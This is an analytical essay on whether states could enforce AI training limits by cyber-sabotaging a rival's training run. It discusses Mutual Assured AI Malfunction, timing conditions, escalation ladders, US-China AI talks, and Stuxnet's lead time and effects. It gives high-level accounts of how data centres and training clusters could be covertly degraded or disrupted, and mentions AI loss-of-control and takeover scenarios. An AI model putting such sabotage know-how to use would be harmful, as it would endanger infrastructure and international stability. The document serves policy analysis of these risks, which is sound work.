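# Cyber sabotage of a rival's AI training run as a fast response to a breached agreement

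## What would it mean to enforce an AI agreement by sabotaging a training run?

Enforcing an AI agreement by sabotage would mean using a cyberattack to disrupt a training run that breaches it. Suppose two states agree not to train AI models beyond a certain size, but one secretly starts to do so and the other finds out partway through. Protests and sanctions can take months to have an effect, and the model may be ready before they do. The proposed cyberattack would act faster and gain the injured state time. The best-known version of this proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence scheme from March 2025 in which states expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that threatens the rivals' survival.

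### The training run as a target

A modern AI model consists largely of numerical settings called weights, hundreds of billions to trillions of them in the largest systems. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that turn data into a working set of weights. A large run uses thousands of accelerators at once, linked together in a cluster. Accelerators are specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). They exchange partial results throughout the run, so they usually sit close together on fast connections, in a data centre with ample power and cooling. When the run ends, the developer has a file of weights that it can copy elsewhere, and sabotaging the training no longer achieves anything.

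Analysts measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps it takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposes a draft treaty that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This limit is strict. By the draft's estimates, two models already public in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the limit, respectively. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a common Nvidia accelerator, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

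A cluster looks like a good target because it is hard to hide and slow to replace. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, points out that data centres and their power sources are visible physical infrastructure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned construction at gigawatt scale will take twelve. One run also needs so many chips working together that a state trying to stop it has only a few places to look.

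Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, attribute the current visibility of AI projects, and their exposure to sabotage, to their need for many thousands of advanced chips, and warn that this could change. Better algorithms and data already let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, so the cluster needed to train a model of a given danger gets smaller each year. Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume, so sabotage that leaves the chips and checkpoints intact may set a violator back only a little.

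### From breach to result

After a violator begins a prohibited training run, some time passes before another party learns of it. This interval is the detection time. Leaders then weigh the evidence and choose a response. If they choose sabotage, any remaining preparation must be finished before the operation can take effect. Meanwhile the run continues and may reach the prohibited result first. The time the violator needs to get from the start of the breach to that result is the breakout time, a term borrowed from nuclear diplomacy, where it means the time a state needs to make enough fissile material for a weapon.

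Write D for detection time, C for the time leaders take to decide, P for the preparation still outstanding when they have decided, and B for breakout time. The response comes in time only if

D + C + P < B.

P is usually shorter than an operation's full lead time, which runs from the start of preparation to the disruptive effect. If the attacker began work years before the breach, most of that time has already passed. A fast response therefore depends heavily on pre-positioned access, a hidden foothold in the target's systems that the attacker gains and keeps before it needs it. Without one, P is the full lead time and the inequality is much harder to satisfy.

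Meeting the condition only means that the attack lands while there is still a run to attack. Sabotage that interrupts a run delays it by some amount, G, and unless something else happens during the delay the violator simply finishes later. Let M be the time that another measure still needs, counted from the moment the attack takes effect. That measure might be sanctions, a negotiated inspection or the revival of the responder's own AI programme. It arrives before the prohibited result if

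D + C + P + M < B + G.

The time to spare, S, is B − (D + C + P). If M is shorter than S, the other measure would have arrived in time without the attack. If M is longer than S + G, the delay from the attack is too short. Sabotage changes the outcome only when M falls between S and S + G, a range as wide as the delay gained.

Arms controllers have reasoned this way before. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) notes that a 1989 United States assessment of the START nuclear treaties distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having timely countermeasures available. Gan builds a similar test for a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. In that model the leader responds to a secret advance by restarting its own development, and neither side uses sabotage. The leader keeps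 its lead if the detection delay plus the restart delay (or the remaining length of the agreed pause, if that is shorter) is less than the follower's catch-up time.

The longer a pause lasts, the less time a follower needs to catch up by cheating. While both sides honour the pause, neither model improves, but both countries go on installing chips, so a follower that cheats later has more computing power. In Gan's example, where computing power doubles every six months, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. Delay in responding also shortens the period in which the monitoring needed to deter cheating is worthwhile for both countries. In the example, that period ends at month 18.9 if the response is instantaneous, month 14.8 if it takes one month and month 10.9 if it takes two.

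These numbers are illustrative. The six-month gap between the countries and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The direction of the effect depends on far fewer assumptions, because any violator whose stock of chips has grown can train the same model faster. For sabotage, this means that B falls as an agreement ages, but D, C and P may not.

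B also depends on what counts as the prohibited result and on where the violator starts. A state that must first build a data centre gives its rivals months of extra warning, while one that diverts a cluster it already runs for permitted purposes, such as serving existing models to customers, gives them none. The prohibited result could be a finished model above the limit, a lead over the rival, or some later and more dangerous stage that the model makes possible. If Gan's follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen model but still loses the longer race once the leader restarts. Whether that breach succeeded depends on whether a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Negotiators would have to settle this in advance, because national leaders who disagree about it will also disagree about how much time they have.

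Decision time is the easiest term to underestimate. Daley's essay opens with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept. AI monitoring would raise the same difficulty. Daley's test case is a treaty that lets either side train large models if it declares the run beforehand and submits to monitoring. Under such a treaty, the breach is concealing an otherwise lawful run, so the evidence will often be a mismatch between chip records and declarations, which the accused state can contest. Daley has the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences, which would shorten C but not remove doubt about the facts.

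### Covert degradation, overt disruption and kinetic attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, arranges the possible attacks on an AI project as a ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyber attack and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. The rungs in the middle differ in what the victim notices.

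Covert degradation is sabotage meant to look like ordinary faults or poor results. Chips fail a little more often than they should, or the run finishes and the model disappoints. Because training is unpredictable even without an attack, the victim may never suspect one, which lowers the risk of retaliation. But a violator that blames its own engineers doesn't learn that cheating has consequences, so covert degradation is a poor signal. Its timing is also unreliable, because when the damage shows up only in the quality of the finished model, even the attacker has to wait until the run ends to see it.

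Overt disruption, such as an outage that halts the cluster, takes effect at once, so it suits a response that has to beat a deadline. But the victim notices immediately and starts repairs, and the length of the delay then depends on how much training progress it had saved and how quickly it can get the cluster working again. Overt disruption also forces the victim's government to choose a public reaction, even if the attacker never claims responsibility.

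A kinetic attack uses physical weapons such as missiles or drones against the data centre or its power supply. Of the three it can do the most lasting damage, because the violator may have to replace buildings and chips rather than just restart software. It is also an open use of force on another state's territory. Hendrycks and his co-authors think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary and want states to get better at cyber attack so that they can avoid kinetic ones. That preference makes sense only if a cyber attack can produce a long enough G.

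### Enforcement, deterrence and prevention

The same attack can serve different ends, and its success means something different in each case.

Enforcement requires a rule that the violator accepted and then broke. Sabotage would aim to stop the prohibited run, or delay it while other pressure brings the violator back into compliance. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists disruption of dangerous development last among its enforcement tools, after export controls, sanctions and visa bans. Finke finds two approaches to enforcement in the literature on AI agreements. In one, a violation leads to sanctions or goes to the United Nations Security Council, as with other treaties. In the other, the parties jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Sabotage would also halt development, but by force rather than by consent.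 It attracts attention because the shared keys do not exist yet, and Finke expects that without them the main reason to comply would be the reputational cost of a violation.

Deterrence works before any breach, and it needs only to make cheating unattractive enough that a state decides not to start. In the baseline example of Gan's model, a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough, at the start of the pause, to make complying as attractive as cheating. A state that cheated anyway would get away with it 68 per cent of the time. A government might accept a 32 per cent chance of success for deterrence, but it would find that far too low for enforcement, which has to stop a run already under way.

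Preventive sabotage needs no agreement: a state sabotages a rival's project because the rival is pulling ahead and the state fears the outcome. MAIM was first meant to describe this situation, in which the red line, the act that triggers a response, is whatever any rival considers an unacceptable risk. Barnett and Scher call it the "Threat of Sabotage" scenario and distinguish it from an agreed halt. They rate its risk of war as high, compared with low for a halt under an agreement, and describe its stability as ambiguous. Without declared runs or a common limit, a state can attack a project that its owner considered ordinary commerce.

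Supporters of MAIM connect prevention and enforcement by arguing that a treaty needs the threat of sabotage anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that states will renege on treaties that have no threat of force behind them, which is too strong as a general statement. In Gan's model, the injured country's threat to restart its own programme can hold an agreement together for a while without any attack. But if racing carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, as the underlying scenario supposes, the injured country would rather keep waiting than restart, and the violator knows it. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable only after about six months. Until then, a response that slows the violator without resuming the race would be useful. This is the best argument for considering sabotage as an enforcement tool, and it holds only if the sabotage can pass both tests of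 timing.

### Whether any agreement limits training

Enforcing an AI treaty or deterring a breach of one is still hypothetical. No agreement between states that limits AI training appears in the public record through November 2026. When Scher and colleagues published their draft, they acknowledged that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist.

The nearest thing to such an agreement is a set of talks between the United States and China. In late September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was to meet by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry gave a similar account and added that the two sides would set up a channel for communicating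 about AI incidents. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two sides to notify each other of accidents and attacks, but not to negotiate comprehensive governance of AI. Even notification would require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agenda of testing practices for advanced models, human control and the incident channel (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and said this would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent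 says*). In the same week Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and places no limit on the size of a training run. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

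## Who has proposed it, and how fast do they say it would work?

The fullest case for sabotaging a rival's AI training is still *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Their sabotage proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is the deterrence part of a wider strategy that also covers keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthening a state's own economy and army. They say that sabotage would be relatively easy, but they don't say how long it would take to prepare.

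### Why a rival would attack

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. If a state racing to build it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to overpower its rivals. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues infer that the rivals will act to disable the project before they learn which one would occur. A state that expects this response has much less reason to try for dominance.

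The argument applies to governments that disagree about whether anyone can control advanced AI, since each has its own reason to attack. But they must all believe that superintelligence is possible and fairly near, and that its owner would gain something close to a monopoly on power. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that announced the paper, Hendrycks concedes that such a monopoly probably requires defeating other states' nuclear deterrents, which he calls "a high bar", but says AI might produce new "superweapons" that could do so. The premise therefore depends on a forecast about weapons that nobody has built, and a government that doubts the forecast could tolerate a rival's lead in AI as it does leads in other technologies.

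Hendrycks argues that sabotage is easy, using the example of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. He says rivals could readily find and target its data centres. Many researchers at American laboratories have backgrounds and family in rival countries, and guarding the project's secrets against a superpower would take so much time and money that it would make America less competitive. He advises developers to protect against terrorists and insiders first, because protecting against states is "a remarkably daunting task".

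These are good reasons to think that a determined state could eventually get into an AI project, but much weaker reasons to think it could do so quickly. An attacker may need a year to understand even a badly defended system, and although satellites can locate a data centre for a missile strike, that doesn't make it easier to hack. "Easy" here means easy relative to the cost of defence, but a response to a breached agreement has to work before the training run finishes.

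The paper's abstract also claims that the standoff already exists, describing MAIM as the position the AI superpowers are in now. The executive summary in Hendrycks's post is more cautious, saying that states are "already approaching" a dynamic like nuclear deterrence and that keeping it stable could require care. A moderator of LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, praised the paper but complained that it presented what Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to happen as inevitable. The complaint has some merit, because they advise states to improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyber attack, and states would hardly need that advice if every project were already vulnerable to a rival's sabotage.

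### What each step of the escalation ladder is for

Espionage is the mildest step. It lets a state learn what a rival is building and how far along it is. Under an agreement, it would help the state detect a breach sooner, and it could provide the evidence leaders need before approving a stronger response.

Covert sabotage comes next, to hold back the project without a confrontation. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

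An attacker too limited by secrecy can switch to an overt cyber attack, which also serves as a warning to the victim's government that more will follow if it continues. Kinetic attacks on data centres follow if cyber attacks fail. The authors imagine leaders justifying such strikes by arguing that a rival's dominance, or its loss of control over an AI, would be worse than the consequences of striking.

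Broader hostilities are the top rung, where a state threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI. These threats are deterrence by punishment, because they are meant to make the rival expect to lose more from the project than it would gain. An attack on a cluster is instead meant to make the prohibited project fail, which is deterrence by denial if the rival foresees it.

Hendrycks wants states to tell each other about their escalation ladders in advance, build AI data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. He suggests that a state could use its ability to disable a project as leverage to get this openness. For example, an AI system might inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complies. The threat of sabotage would then help get an agreement verified, well before anyone had to enforce it.

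Escalating one step at a time uses up the time that a fast response is supposed to save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prohibited run takes 120 days. A rival detects it on day 30, takes ten days to decide on covert degradation, for which it already has access, and starts the sabotage on day 40. If the effect shows only in the finished model, the attacker learns of a failure after the run has ended. Even if spies can report on day 100 that training is going normally, another ten days of deliberation delay the overt attack to day 110, with ten days of training left. Had the attacker begun with overt disruption, it would have struck on day 40, with 80 days left.

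A state enforcing a deadline would therefore have to skip the covert step or run both operations in parallel. Skipping it would mean giving up the restraint that makes gradual escalation attractive, and the violator would get less warning before the first serious attack. Gradual escalation suits a long rivalry in which each side has time to reconsider, but whether it suits a treaty breach depends on how early the breach is discovered.

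### From sabotage to the threat of sabotage

The wording of the central claim changed after the paper's release. In the first executive summary, states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the revised paper, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence".

The revision replaces an attack with the threat of one. It also narrows the target from competing projects, which almost any rival laboratory runs, to destabilising ones. Neither wording sets a threshold, but negotiators could define "destabilising" in an agreement, for instance as a training run above an agreed size, whereas no treaty could forbid a rival to compete. The narrower target therefore brings MAIM closer to enforcing an agreement.

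Other statements of the idea fall between the two. In the abstract, rivals respond to a bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, rivals would "threaten or employ" sabotage to deter or disrupt a project. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy review of the argument, reads the original as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop each other from racing, with cyber attacks on data centres or even strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

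By September 2025 the claim had a stricter trigger. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, restated it as a threat to "preemptively sabotage" projects that states see as imminent threats to their survival. Strategists usually call an attack preventive if it aims at a danger that may develop later, and pre-emptive if the danger is about to arrive. Hendrycks and Khoja use both words and say little about the difference. A preventive attacker can choose when to strike and spend years preparing, but a pre-emptive attacker must act soon after the warning, so it has to be almost ready beforehand. Enforcing an agreement is similar to pre-emption because the attacker is not allowed to strike before the breach and may have little time after it.

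### Months for the rival and no figure for the attacker

*Superintelligence Strategy* is more specific about how fast a dangerous project could move. The main danger it describes is an intelligence recursion, fully automated AI research in which AI systems build their successors. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, and suggests that this could fit a decade of AI development into a year. Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months and to be open to disruption throughout. The case for MAIM depends heavily on this duration, because a rival could not interrupt a recursion that was over in a day or two.

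But a recursion that lasts months gives a rival time to act only if the other terms in the inequality are small. If the recursion takes six months, the rival learns of it after two and its leaders need one more to decide, three months remain for any outstanding preparation and the attack. That is plenty of time for a state whose operation is ready, but too little for one that has to start from nothing and needs a year.

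Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate how long an attacker would need to gain access to a rival's training cluster, to learn enough about it to produce a chosen effect, or to test the operation before relying on it. They also do not estimate how long access would last or how long an attack would interrupt training, so a reader cannot work out how many attacks it would take to delay a recursion by, say, half a year. They do say that building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, which supports their view that a racing state cannot quickly put its project out of reach of missiles. That figure has little bearing on cyber attack, which does not depend on whether the data centre is underground.

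One of the few estimates of how long an interruption would last comes from an anonymous reader of Hendrycks's post, who asserted that cyber attacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than "days to weeks" and that the United States has dozens of major data centre campuses. The comment cites no evidence, so it is a weak estimate. But the duration matters a great deal, because a two-week delay in a six-month recursion would be only a nuisance to the violator, and the attacker would have to repeat the sabotage many times against engineers who were now looking for it.

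Hendrycks counts his months from the start of the recursion, by which point someone has already trained AI systems capable of doing the research. Under an agreement that limited the size of training runs, the breach would come earlier, at the start of the run that produces those systems. A state enforcing the limit would therefore have the length of that run to respond, as well as any recursion that followed. This is an advantage over MAIM without an agreement, provided that the state detects the run.

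### Sabotage in other accounts of an AI race

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which considers a national American effort to build superintelligence, also warns of sabotage through the supply chain. Most advanced AI chips are fabricated and packaged in Taiwan, and according to the paper, a project built from existing components could have Chinese "trojan horses" inside its data centres, ready for surveillance or sabotage. Moving the supply chains to the United States would take years that the project might not have.

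In this account, the attack would be fast once the attacker's leaders ordered it, because almost all the preparation would have been done before the equipment reached the data centre. Counted from the first steps, the whole operation could take years. The defender's remedy is also slow, so a state could know about the weakness for a long time without being able to remove it. A state could also have the opportunity to plant such components without having done so.

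*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a less successful attack. In the story, China steals the weights of the leading American company's model in February 2027, and the US president authorises cyber attacks on China's main AI project in response. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has gathered much of its computing power at a protected site that is cut off from outside networks.

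*AI 2027* is a story, so it isn't evidence that such an attack would fail. But it comes from people who expect AI to advance extremely fast and have no obvious reason to play down the stakes, and it assumes the target is hard to sabotage, while MAIM assumes it is easy. The disagreement is partly about timing. In *AI 2027* the president orders the sabotage after the theft, against a site that the other side has already hardened. Hendrycks and colleagues describe states developing the means of attack long before they need them. Both could be right, in which case the result would depend on whether the attacker or the defender started preparing earlier.

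### The CNAS study and the Chinese response

In August 2026, the idea of stopping a rival's AI project reached a more conventional part of the Washington policy world with *Superpowers and AGI*, a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official on Asia, helped found the think tank in 2007. The study's lead author, Jacob Stokes, is also a former White House official. The study assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already here, and considers what the United States and China might do. Stokes presents this as "informed speculation" rather than a forecast.

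The study divides the competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. The choice about sabotage is most pressing in the second phase, when the trailing state can still hope to stop its rival from reaching AGI. Stokes recommends a scenario exercise to work out when and how American leaders might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. He also wants Washington to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, to open diplomatic channels with China about AI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets there first. He does not recommend attacking a Chinese data centre.

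At an online event about the study, he went further and said the United States should start preparing for extreme measures, including state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. He said agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence would justify them. Settling the standard of evidence beforehand would shorten the decision time. An exercise could also reveal that an option leaders had counted on would not be ready in time, which is probably its most useful function for cyber sabotage.

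Two of the study's findings weaken the premise behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. If he is right, a state that lost the race to train the model could still respond afterwards, though no longer by sabotaging the run, and so would have less reason to risk an attack during training. He also finds that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley, though it is moving up Beijing's list of priorities. A government that does not regard AGI as decisive is less likely to attack an American project to prevent it, so the threat of sabotage may be weaker on the Chinese side.

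According to the study, AGI might arrive gradually or without outsiders being able to observe it, which would blur the study's four phases together. A response that waits for a rival to reach the cusp of AGI would then have no clear starting signal. The size of a training run is easier to measure, so it is a better trigger for an agreement, even though it only roughly indicates how dangerous the resulting model will be.

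In September 2026 Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, called the study "highly inflammatory". Its commentary focuses on military strikes and the phrase "preemptive strike", and says that talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure is "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stresses CNAS's closeness to official Washington and that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also notes that Stokes himself accepted that such options could cause severe tension and raise the danger of military escalation.

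The newspaper treats a study that examines strikes as one that advocates them, which goes beyond what Stokes recommends. Its broader objection is harder to dismiss. If any country may label another's supercomputers, chip plants, power grids or communications hubs a "strategic threat", none of that infrastructure is safe from cyber attack or bombing. But the commentary is a newspaper's opinion and does not commit Beijing to anything. Because it objects to armed force, it is also a poor guide to how China's leaders would treat a cyber attack that halted a training run without destroying the building.

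## How long did Stuxnet take to prepare, and how far did it set Iran back?

Stuxnet took between two and four years to prepare, depending on whether its first version worked, and it set Iran's nuclear programme back by two years at most. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the malware with covert sabotage of an AI project, and sceptics of cyber attack cite it just as often. It targeted the Natanz Fuel Enrichment Plant, where Iran spins uranium gas in centrifuges to enrich it for reactors or, with further enrichment, for weapons. The centrifuges ran in linked groups of 164, called cascades. The usual model, the IR-1, was an old and fragile design, and many broke without any attack.

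### From the first traces to discovery

*Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013), a study by the security company Symantec, traces the malware back to November 2005, when someone registered the internet domains that the attackers later used to communicate with its earliest known version. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013), a German specialist in industrial control systems, reconstructs what the attackers were trying to achieve at each stage by comparing the code with inspectors' reports and with photographs of the plant that Iran had released.

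The United States and Israel have never officially acknowledged the operation, but most analysts attribute it to them. In June 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the programme, code-named Olympic Games, began in 2006 under President George W. Bush.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2003 | Britain, France and Germany ask Iran to suspend enrichment, and Iran agrees |
| November 2005 | Someone registers the domains for the earliest known version |
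| 2006 | Iran resumes enrichment; Olympic Games begins, by Sanger's account |
| November 2007 | An unknown person submits a copy of the early version to a public malware-scanning service, and no antivirus company understands it |
| June 2009 | The attackers build a new version that damages centrifuges in a different way |
| November 2009 to January 2010 | At least 11 cascades at Natanz go out of use |
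| March and April 2010 | The attackers build two more versions |
| Summer 2010 | A Belarusian antivirus company discovers Stuxnet |
| August 2010 | Iran's telecommunications provider blocks the attackers' servers |

Both the low and high estimates of the lead time are uncertain. The domains may have served some other purpose first, which would explain why they are older than the programme Sanger describes. Work on Stuxnet may also have begun before 2005. Langner points out that saboteurs had previously supplied Iran with doctored mechanical and electrical parts, and he thinks Stuxnet's makers drew on the same experts. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who has written about the case for more than a decade, now treats Stuxnet as one part of two decades of separate campaigns, according to the Hertie School's notice of his talk there.

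McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether the 2007 version damaged anything. The attackers later changed their method, which suggests that the 2007 version fell short. If it did work, the first effect came about two years after the attackers registered the domains. The first large recorded loss of centrifuges came about four years after registration.

The closest thing in this case to a breached agreement is Iran's ending of its voluntary suspension of enrichment in 2006. If the domains were part of the operation, preparation had already begun by then, but the first known version surfaced one to two years after enrichment resumed, and the large loss of centrifuges came three to four years after. An attack on that schedule would come too late to disrupt a training run that lasted only months.

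### Why it took years

The attackers needed detailed knowledge of one secret plant. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that tracks nuclear programmes, observed that the attackers seemed to know which devices controlled the centrifuge motors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not know this, even though its inspectors visited regularly, because Iran never let them look closely enough. Langner also suggests that the attackers' intelligence about the plant was extremely detailed.

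The attackers also had to reproduce part of the plant to test their code. Langner argues that nobody could have expected code this complex to work without thorough testing, and that this required a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty machines respond differently.

Natanz kept its control systems off the internet, so Stuxnet had to travel on equipment that people carried in, mostly contractors who did not know it was infected. The attackers could not choose the day it arrived. Albright and colleagues estimated that Stuxnet could have taken months to get from the first infected computers in Iran to the control systems.

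Once inside, Stuxnet still acted slowly. The first version could wait about 30 days for the plant to reach steady operation before interfering with the flow of gas. The later one changed the centrifuges' speed for 15 minutes, left them alone for about 27 days, changed it again for 50 minutes and repeated the cycle. The long waits made the damage look more like ordinary breakage but also delayed it.

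Over the years Iran also changed the number and arrangement of centrifuges in a cascade, and Langner says these changes would have made the first attack useless. The 2009 version targeted different equipment, and McDonald and colleagues found its code different enough to suggest that other developers had joined the project. It also spread by itself from computer to computer. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost the people who used to bring the malware close to its target. But malware that spreads is easier to notice, and this version led to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010.

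### Broken centrifuges and steady output

In November 2009 the IAEA counted 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz, the most until then. Its next report, in February 2010, showed that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in module A26, one section of the plant. The 11 cascades held 1,804 machines. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in this period, or 11.5 per cent of the peak. Inspectors' cameras recorded workers hauling out many crates of broken equipment over about six months, according to a Washington Post report, *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011). By the late summer of 2010 Iran had 8,856 centrifuges installed, more than before the losses.

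Stuxnet may not have caused all 1,000 failures. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to ten per cent of the machines could fail in a normal year, or up to 435 in six months at the peak number of machines. Module A26 had 12 cascades enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. The attackers compiled their new version on 22 June, so it had very little time to cause the first drop. A bad batch of centrifuges could also explain the failures, although Albright and colleagues doubt it because the machines had run for months before they failed. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that malicious software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

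Iran's output of low-enriched uranium held up throughout, and the production rate rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when centrifuge losses were heaviest. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, put average production in three successive reporting periods of 2010 at 120, 116 and 133 kilograms a month. Jones (2011), in *Cyber Attack, What Cyber Attack?*, found the rate still steady in the IAEA report of February 2011. In November 2010 Iran stopped enriching for up to a week, for reasons that remain unclear, and would have lost about 30 kilograms of production at its usual rate. Over a longer period, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

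Production could rise while centrifuges broke because Iran had far more machines than it was using. In the late summer of 2010, only 3,772 of its 8,856 centrifuges were enriching uranium. Albright and colleagues suggest that operators may also have repaired the producing cascades first. They add that Natanz was still making much less than its centrifuges were designed to produce, so production might have risen more without Stuxnet.

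### How long was the delay?

Sanger reported internal US government estimates that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, and Langner also estimates two years. Both estimates depend on how fast the programme would have grown without the attack, which nobody can observe. They could be right about Iran's plans for expansion even though its stockpile of enriched uranium never stopped growing. The Institute for Science and International Security came to roughly that conclusion in February 2011. In passages that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted, it said Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion and used up a limited supply of centrifuges, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

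Barzashka (2013), then a researcher at King's College London, concludes from the inspection data in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that even this much is doubtful. She calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the 2009 version may have helped Iran in the end, because it exposed weaknesses that Iran could fix while the rest of the world believed the programme had stalled. The numbers support her on output, which would also matter most to a state estimating how soon a rival could break out. Her claim of a net benefit is weaker. Iran kept adding centrifuges and enriching to higher levels after 2010, but it might have done both without being attacked.

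She also thinks the attack came at the wrong time. Firstpost quotes her saying that if Iran had already been making weapons-grade material, a cyber attack could have bought other countries valuable time to deal with the threat by other means. But in 2009 and 2010 Iran was not on the verge of building a bomb. The interim agreement that froze parts of the programme came in November 2013, almost four years after the losses at Natanz. Even the largest estimate of the delay is only about half that long.

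Lindsay similarly says in "Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare" (2013) that Stuxnet "at best" slowed the rate of enrichment temporarily. He uses the case to dispute a popular belief that cyber attack favours the weak and is easier than defence. Only a strong state could have supplied the expertise and organisation Stuxnet required, and the result was modest.

The attackers may have wanted a modest result. Langner calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon" and thinks they could have wrecked far more centrifuges at once. The first version monitored the strain on the machines and stopped before it caused a catastrophe. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that this version attacked only six of a module's 18 cascades, which could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. The slow damage also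 left Iran's engineers wondering whether they were incompetent. It is hard to attribute this frustration to Stuxnet, though, because Langner also says Iran had struggled with the centrifuge design long before the malware existed.

He argues that the attackers held back because destroying everything would have gained no more time. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in reserve. Pakistan still built its bomb after an earthquake destroyed 4,000 of its centrifuges in 1981. A later incident at Natanz hit the supply of replacements instead, when an explosion and fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges, as Zetter recounts in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*.

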